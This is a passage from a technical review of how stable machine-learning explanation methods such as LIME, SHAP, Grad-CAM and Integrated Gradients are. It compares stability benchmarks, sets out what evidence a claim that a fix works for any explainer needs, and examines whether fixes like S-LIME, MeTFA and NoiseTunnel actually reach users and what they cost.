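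Kamath and colleagues also report that about 70% of the answers in a survey agreed with LENS and 30% with top-$k$ overlap. They counted an answer for LENS if the participant found the two maps the same, found them different but both relevant to the image, or preferred the map from the disturbed image. Only a preference for the original map counted for top-$k$ overlap, so this scoring favoured LENS.

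FASS has a more serious version of the same problem. It compares the maps pixel by pixel without first undoing the rotation or shift, so an explanation that correctly follows an object across the image gets a lower score. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar found lower stability under rotation and shifts (0.497) than under noise and brightness changes (0.557), and concluded that noise-only benchmarks overestimate robustness. Misalignment could account for some or all of that gap.

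They report three measures separately, which is more informative than giving only their average. SSIM compares local patterns in the two maps, Spearman correlation compares the whole ranking, and the Jaccard index compares the top 100 of 150,528 values. These are the ImageNet results.

| Explainer | SSIM | Spearman, rescaled | Jaccard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
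| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The second column rescales correlation to run from 0 to 1, so unrelated rankings score 0.5. Integrated Gradients' score of 0.603 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of only about 0.21, and LIME's 0.582 to about 0.16. These scores hardly support Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's description of LIME's feature ranking as comparatively well preserved.

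Grad-CAM was the most stable of the four explainers on every model and data set in FASS, including the Vision Transformer ViT-B/16. Nishankar and colleagues tested the same four explainers on ViT-B/16 with max-sensitivity, and Grad-CAM scored worst, at 1.94 compared with 1.11 for Integrated Gradients (lower is better). On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM was the most stable in both benchmarks. Both ViT-B/16 results may be right, because the studies used different disturbances and Nishankar and colleagues didn't discard cases where the prediction changed. But a researcher testing a fix for Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 could describe its stability before the fix as excellent or poor, depending on the benchmark.

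The same problem arises with tables. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes repeated comparisons of SHAP explanations on a credit data set. About 0% of the comparisons exceeded the instability threshold when judged by the distance between the lists of scores, but 10–65% did when judged by which features made the top three. LENS can't resolve this disagreement because table columns don't have neighbours the way pixels do.

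In August 2026, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, proposed asking how much of a ranking one can trust. They run an explainer many times on the same input and estimate the distribution of each feature's score. For two features with distributions $p$ and $q$, the separation is

$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)},$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features for which every pair has a separation of at least 0.9.

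If two scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, this threshold requires their averages to be at least about 2.7 standard deviations apart. At that distance, two independent scores would swap ranks in about 3% of runs. SHAP's scores for debt and missed payments in the loan example differ by 0.10, so they would meet the threshold if their standard deviation were below about 0.037.

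Conti and colleagues ran each explainer 50 times on 50 cases from each of four tabular data sets. For a random forest, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME in every case on two data sets, in 96% of cases on the third and in 74% on the fourth. Five runs gave similar separation values on most of the data, so the measure needn't take much computation. However, it measures only stability between runs, and they point out that an explainer that gives arbitrary but constant scores can receive the maximum value.

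### Tests that don't fit every explainer

Some measures can't compare all explainers even in principle. Separability is uninformative for Integrated Gradients because its repeated runs are identical. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, two of the explainers use a transformer's attention and ran on only one of the eight models, which left 14 of the 104 explainer-model combinations empty.

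Faithfulness tests also have gaps. Gan and colleagues write that MeTFA "can be applied to any feature attribution method", but they ran the insertion and deletion tests on only three of their five main image explainers. They left out LIME because its binary maps don't rank the pixels, and the plain gradient because, they say, it isn't designed to highlight the features that support a prediction.

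The MeTFA paper contains no evidence about how the method affects faithfulness for two of the explainers it stabilised most. For LIME, at least, ranking the patches by their regression coefficients would have made the faithfulness tests possible.

The difficulty of comparing explainers fairly is a better argument for method-specific fixes than the number of tests. S-LIME only needed a measure of whether repeated LIME runs select the same features. A claim to improve every explainer has to be tested with measures that are fair to all of them, and none of the metrics above clearly qualifies.

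### The least evidence for "any attribution method"

A claim that a fix "works with any attribution method" may mean that it accepts any explainer's scores, which one can check by reading the algorithm, or that it improves any explainer, which takes experiments to show. No one can test every explainer, but a small sample can refute a general claim. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, measured how much explanations of chest X-ray classifiers changed when they fine-tuned the models. With the explainer LayerCAM, InceptionV3 kept more of its explanation (an overlap of 0.777) than DenseNet201 did (0.699). With the closely related Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 kept more (0.690, compared with 0.643 for InceptionV3). Elangovan and Ting conclude that researchers should either test stability claims with several attribution methods or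 limit them to the one they used.

The same rule suits fixes. A claim to improve explainers in general should have at least this support:

- The study includes an explainer from each main family: one that queries masked inputs, such as LIME or Kernel SHAP; a plain gradient; a path method, such as Integrated Gradients; and one that uses internal activity, such as Grad-CAM. Their instability has different causes.
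- It covers at least two model architectures and two data sets, and the settings of the fix stay the same throughout.
- It compares the fix with a plain average of the same repeated explanations. For explainers that sample, it also gives the unrepaired version the same total number of queries.
- It measures stability only where the prediction holds and reports how often that is. It uses one measure based on the scores and one based on their ranking, and gives the results that constant and random attributions would receive.
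- It tests faithfulness on the original input with a measure that can score every explainer in the study.
- It reports each explainer separately, because an average can hide one that got worse.

This takes the equivalent of 324,000 explanations, about 5% of the number in the full FASS grid. Four explainers, two architectures and two data sets make 16 combinations. The baselines without a fix take 24,000 explanations, with 500 images per data set, each in its original form and under two disturbances. A fix that uses ten copies adds 240,000, and giving LIME ten times its usual queries takes as much work as another 60,000.

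MeTFA comes closer to this standard than most fixes, but its experiments include no path method and do not settle the question of faithfulness for LIME and the gradient. They support the claim that MeTFA stabilises many explainers, but not that it improves every explainer.

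## Which fixes reach users

A fix that passes all of these tests helps users only if they find it, install it and pay to run it. Defenders of method-specific work argue that repairing LIME helps the most people because it has so many users. Those who favor general-purpose fixes argue that researchers have already produced dozens of LIME variants, and that a single wrapper (software that runs around any explainer) spares users from choosing among them. Both arguments depend on which tools people install.

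### How many people use LIME

Knab and colleagues report that 21,343 papers had cited the original LIME paper by 21 January 2025. These citations are evidence of LIME's influence among researchers, but they don't measure how much it is used, because a paper may cite LIME only to criticise it and a bank may run LIME every day without publishing anything.

Download counts are a somewhat closer measure of use. The *lime* page on DepScope, a service that rates software packages, gives an undated count of about 112,700 downloads a week for LIME's Python package, or roughly 480,000 a month. ClickHouse's *shap* dashboard showed 7.5 million downloads of the SHAP package in one month of spring 2025. The two counts may come from different years, but that alone is unlikely to explain a fifteenfold gap. If the number of users decides which explainer to repair first, these counts favor SHAP.

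Both figures count downloads, not people. The records behind such statistics log each file download and the program that made it, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*. PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to shap* warns that counts may include automated builds and mirror sites. A test server that reinstalls SHAP every hour adds about 720 downloads a month, while an analyst who installed it two years ago and uses it daily adds none.

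There appear to be no public data on how many explanations people produce, which settings they choose or which decisions they base on the results. This matters particularly for SHAP, because its package includes both Kernel SHAP and an exact explainer for tree models. People who use only the exact explainer would gain nothing from a repair to Kernel SHAP's sampling, and the download figures don't distinguish them from people who use Kernel SHAP.

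### What people get when they install LIME

The latest release of LIME's package on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, is from 26 June 2020, and DepScope rates the package's maintenance 0 out of 25. S-LIME appeared in 2021 and GLIME in 2023, so people who install the package today get neither fix. Zhou and colleagues published their S-LIME code separately, but users have to know about the paper to look for it.

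LIME's users are also spread over several implementations, so a fix to one doesn't reach users of the others. The statistical language R has its own version, tidymodels' *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, whose maintainer works at the software company Posit. Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch models, includes another.

S-LIME's fix does not cover the default settings of LIME's Python package. S-LIME adds a significance test to the Lasso step, but the package's documentation lists Lasso as an option, not the default. By default, if the user asks for six features or fewer, the package adds them one at a time by forward selection. If the user asks for more, it fits all the features at once and keeps those with the largest products of weight and value. The default for tables is ten features, so an ordinary explanation involves no sequence of choices for S-LIME to test.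 *S-LIME* notes that the test could also stabilise forward selection, but someone would have to build that version.

Zhou and colleagues compared S-LIME with LIME at 1,000 samples, but the LIME package draws 5,000 by default for tabular data and 1,000 for images. Using 5,000 samples would have cut LIME's sampling error by more than half. S-LIME's advantage over LIME with default settings on tabular data is therefore probably smaller than in the published comparison.

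Users of the package can already do manually some of what S-LIME automates. One argument sets the number of samples, so a user can request 10,000 and repeat the run to see whether the top features change. Another fixes the random seed, which makes repeated runs agree perfectly without extra computation. Fixing the seed doesn't make the scores more accurate, because it only repeats the same random draw, and a colleague with a different seed may still get a different explanation.

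SHAP's package is much more actively maintained. SHAP's *Release notes* list version 0.50.0 in November 2025, 0.51.0 in March 2026 and 0.52.0 in May 2026. From version 0.44.0 onwards, they mention neither RoSHAP nor Neighbourhood SHAP, so active maintenance hasn't brought these fixes to users either, though it has brought others. Version 0.47.1, released in March 2025, corrected wrong SHAP values for tree models with missing data. Version 0.52.0 logs a message when the software uses only a sample of the background data, which can alter the scores.

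These small corrections show the best case for repairing one popular explainer, because users of a maintained package can get a fix through an ordinary upgrade without knowing that anything was wrong. SHAP users can currently get fixes this way, but someone would first have to resume publishing releases of LIME's original Python package.

### Choosing among the variants

Knab and colleagues' survey lists 48 LIME variants and tags 20 of them as addressing stability. It classifies six of the 20 as working on text, tables and images, eight as working only on tables, three only on images and three only on time series. Someone with a table of loan data therefore has 14 variants to consider, and someone with photographs has nine.

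Several of the candidates need data, models or computation that LIME does not. DLIME needs the training data. ALIME trains an autoencoder, a network that learns compressed descriptions of the data. SEGAL needs a generative model. G-LIME first runs ordinary LIME on every training example to estimate which features matter overall. With 10,000 loan records and 5,000 queries per record, the lender would have to run 50 million queries before it could explain its first new decision.

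The user also has little evidence for choosing among them. Half of the methods in the survey have no public code. Many papers compare a new variant only with the original LIME, which doesn't show whether it beats the other 19. When researchers do include another variant, it is often S-LIME or BayLIME, which uses Bayesian regression and can incorporate prior knowledge. Knab and colleagues attribute this to the public code for both, so other researchers may never test a good variant that lacks code.

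To help users choose, they maintain a website that lists the variants with links to any available code. They also describe a tool that selects an explainer automatically, but only from the original methods, not the later improvements. The shared evaluation framework they recommend for LIME would help more, since users can't tell from a list of links which variant works best.

Perhaps half of the 14 variants can't be tried without reimplementing them from the published description. This makes the case for a wrapper stronger than the number of variants suggests, since a developer could try 14 existing programs in a few days.

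### The wrapper that already exists

Captum includes such a wrapper, NoiseTunnel, which adds Gaussian noise to an input several times, runs an explainer on each noisy copy and combines the results. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* presents it as a way to smooth the results of any attribution method. The *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists it as compatible with all 18 entries above it, including Integrated Gradients, occlusion and sampled Shapley values. LIME isn't among the 18, but NoiseTunnel accepts any explainer that follows Captum's standard format, so it should also work with Captum's LIME.

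NoiseTunnel returns the mean of the scores, the mean of their squares or their variance. The mean is the same smoothing that SmoothGrad uses, and the variance can show users which scores are unstable. NoiseTunnel offers no median, significance test or certificate. The Captum code keeps only running totals of the scores and their squares, so adding MeTFA's median would require storing the scores for every noisy copy. Users probably lose little without the median, because a plain mean achieved most of MeTFA's stability gain in the gradient experiments.

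Users of a wrapper still have to choose its settings, and NoiseTunnel's defaults show how easily those choices can go wrong. By default, it makes five noisy copies of each input, while Smilkov and colleagues saw improvement up to about 50. The default noise has a standard deviation of 1.0. For photographs with colours from 0 to 1, that is five to ten times the amount they used and would obscure the picture. For photographs normalised in the usual way for ImageNet models, the colours span about 4.4 units, so the default is only slightly more noise, relative to that span, than they used.

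NoiseTunnel is harder to use on tables, partly because it applies the same amount of noise to every column. If the loan table records income in dollars and missed payments as a count, noise of 1.0 leaves income practically unchanged but can turn one missed payment into none or two. The developer has to rescale the columns first, and even then a noisy copy may contain an impossible value, such as 1.4 missed payments.

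The wrapper argument also depends on there being only one wrapper. Besides NoiseTunnel's three ways of combining scores, there are already MeTFA, the kernel smoothing of Yeh and colleagues, AdaptGrad and optimised aggregation. If researchers keep publishing general-purpose fixes at this rate, users will face the same problem as with LIME's variants. For now, Captum's users mostly avoid this problem because the library offers one documented wrapper.

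A developer has to call NoiseTunnel explicitly, and someone who doesn't know that attributions can be unstable has no reason to. A fix inside the explainer has an advantage here, because the explainer's maintainers can make it the default.

### What the user pays

The table compares the work for one explanation. The last row assumes 50 steps for Integrated Gradients and NoiseTunnel's default of five copies.

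| Route | Work per explanation | What the user needs | Settings the fix adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, package defaults | 1,000 queries for an image, 5,000 for a table row | Query access; for tables, training data or summary statistics | None |
| S-LIME, breast cancer settings | 1,000 to 10,000 queries if it reuses samples | As for LIME | Starting sample, ceiling, significance level |
| LIME with MeTFA, ten copies | 10,000 queries for an image, 50,000 for a table row | As for LIME | Type and strength of noise, number of copies, significance level |
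| Integrated Gradients with NoiseTunnel | 250 forward and backward passes | The network in PyTorch, a baseline | Strength of noise, number of copies, way of combining |

For an image, MeTFA raises LIME's 1,000 queries to 10,000, which is also S-LIME's ceiling on the breast cancer data. MeTFA uses all 10,000 for every explanation, while S-LIME uses that many only for the hard ones. If a quarter of a lender's explanations reached the ceiling and the rest passed every test at 1,000, S-LIME would average 3,250 queries. At a tenth of a cent per query, that is $3.25 per explanation, compared with $10 for MeTFA.

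S-LIME's ceiling limits the number of samples in each round, not the total. If the algorithm doesn't reuse its earlier samples, a run with rounds of 1,000, 3,800 and 10,000 samples takes 14,800 queries. On harder problems S-LIME can also need more queries than MeTFA, since its ceiling for the sepsis network was ten times what MeTFA would use with LIME at 1,000 samples.

A user whose only concern is that repeated runs disagree has little reason to take on the extra computation of MeTFA's averaging over noisy inputs. They could first try GLIME's sampling, which needs no additional queries, or draw more samples.

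LIME's default number of samples also depends on the software. Captum's documentation for *Lime* gives a default of 25, compared with 5,000 for tables in the original package. With Captum's default, MeTFA with ten copies would take only 250 queries, but each of the ten explanations would be fitted to just 25 samples. For an image with 20 superpixels, that is barely more than the number of coefficients. Anyone who reports that a wrapper made LIME take ten times as much computation should therefore also give the number of samples.

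A wrapper takes much less computation with gradient methods. Ten copies of a plain gradient take ten forward and backward passes, fewer than LIME needs for a single explanation under any of these defaults. Gan and colleagues add that the copies can run in parallel, so a user with enough hardware may hardly notice the delay. Running them in parallel doesn't reduce the bill from a service that charges per query.

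Access to the model and its data limits an auditor's choice of fix before resources do. An auditor who can only query the model can't use Integrated Gradients, with or without a wrapper. Even LIME's package needs some of the lender's data to explain predictions on tables. By default, it needs either the training set or each column's mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation, along with the possible values and their frequencies.

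MeTFA's significance level matters little. When Gan and colleagues lowered it from 0.05 to 0.0001 with 50 copies, the gradient's stability hardly changed. The type of noise matters more, but they tested it only on images and text, and it isn't obvious what kind would suit a table of loan data. A lender using MeTFA has to decide for itself how much an applicant's income or debt can change before the explanation should change.
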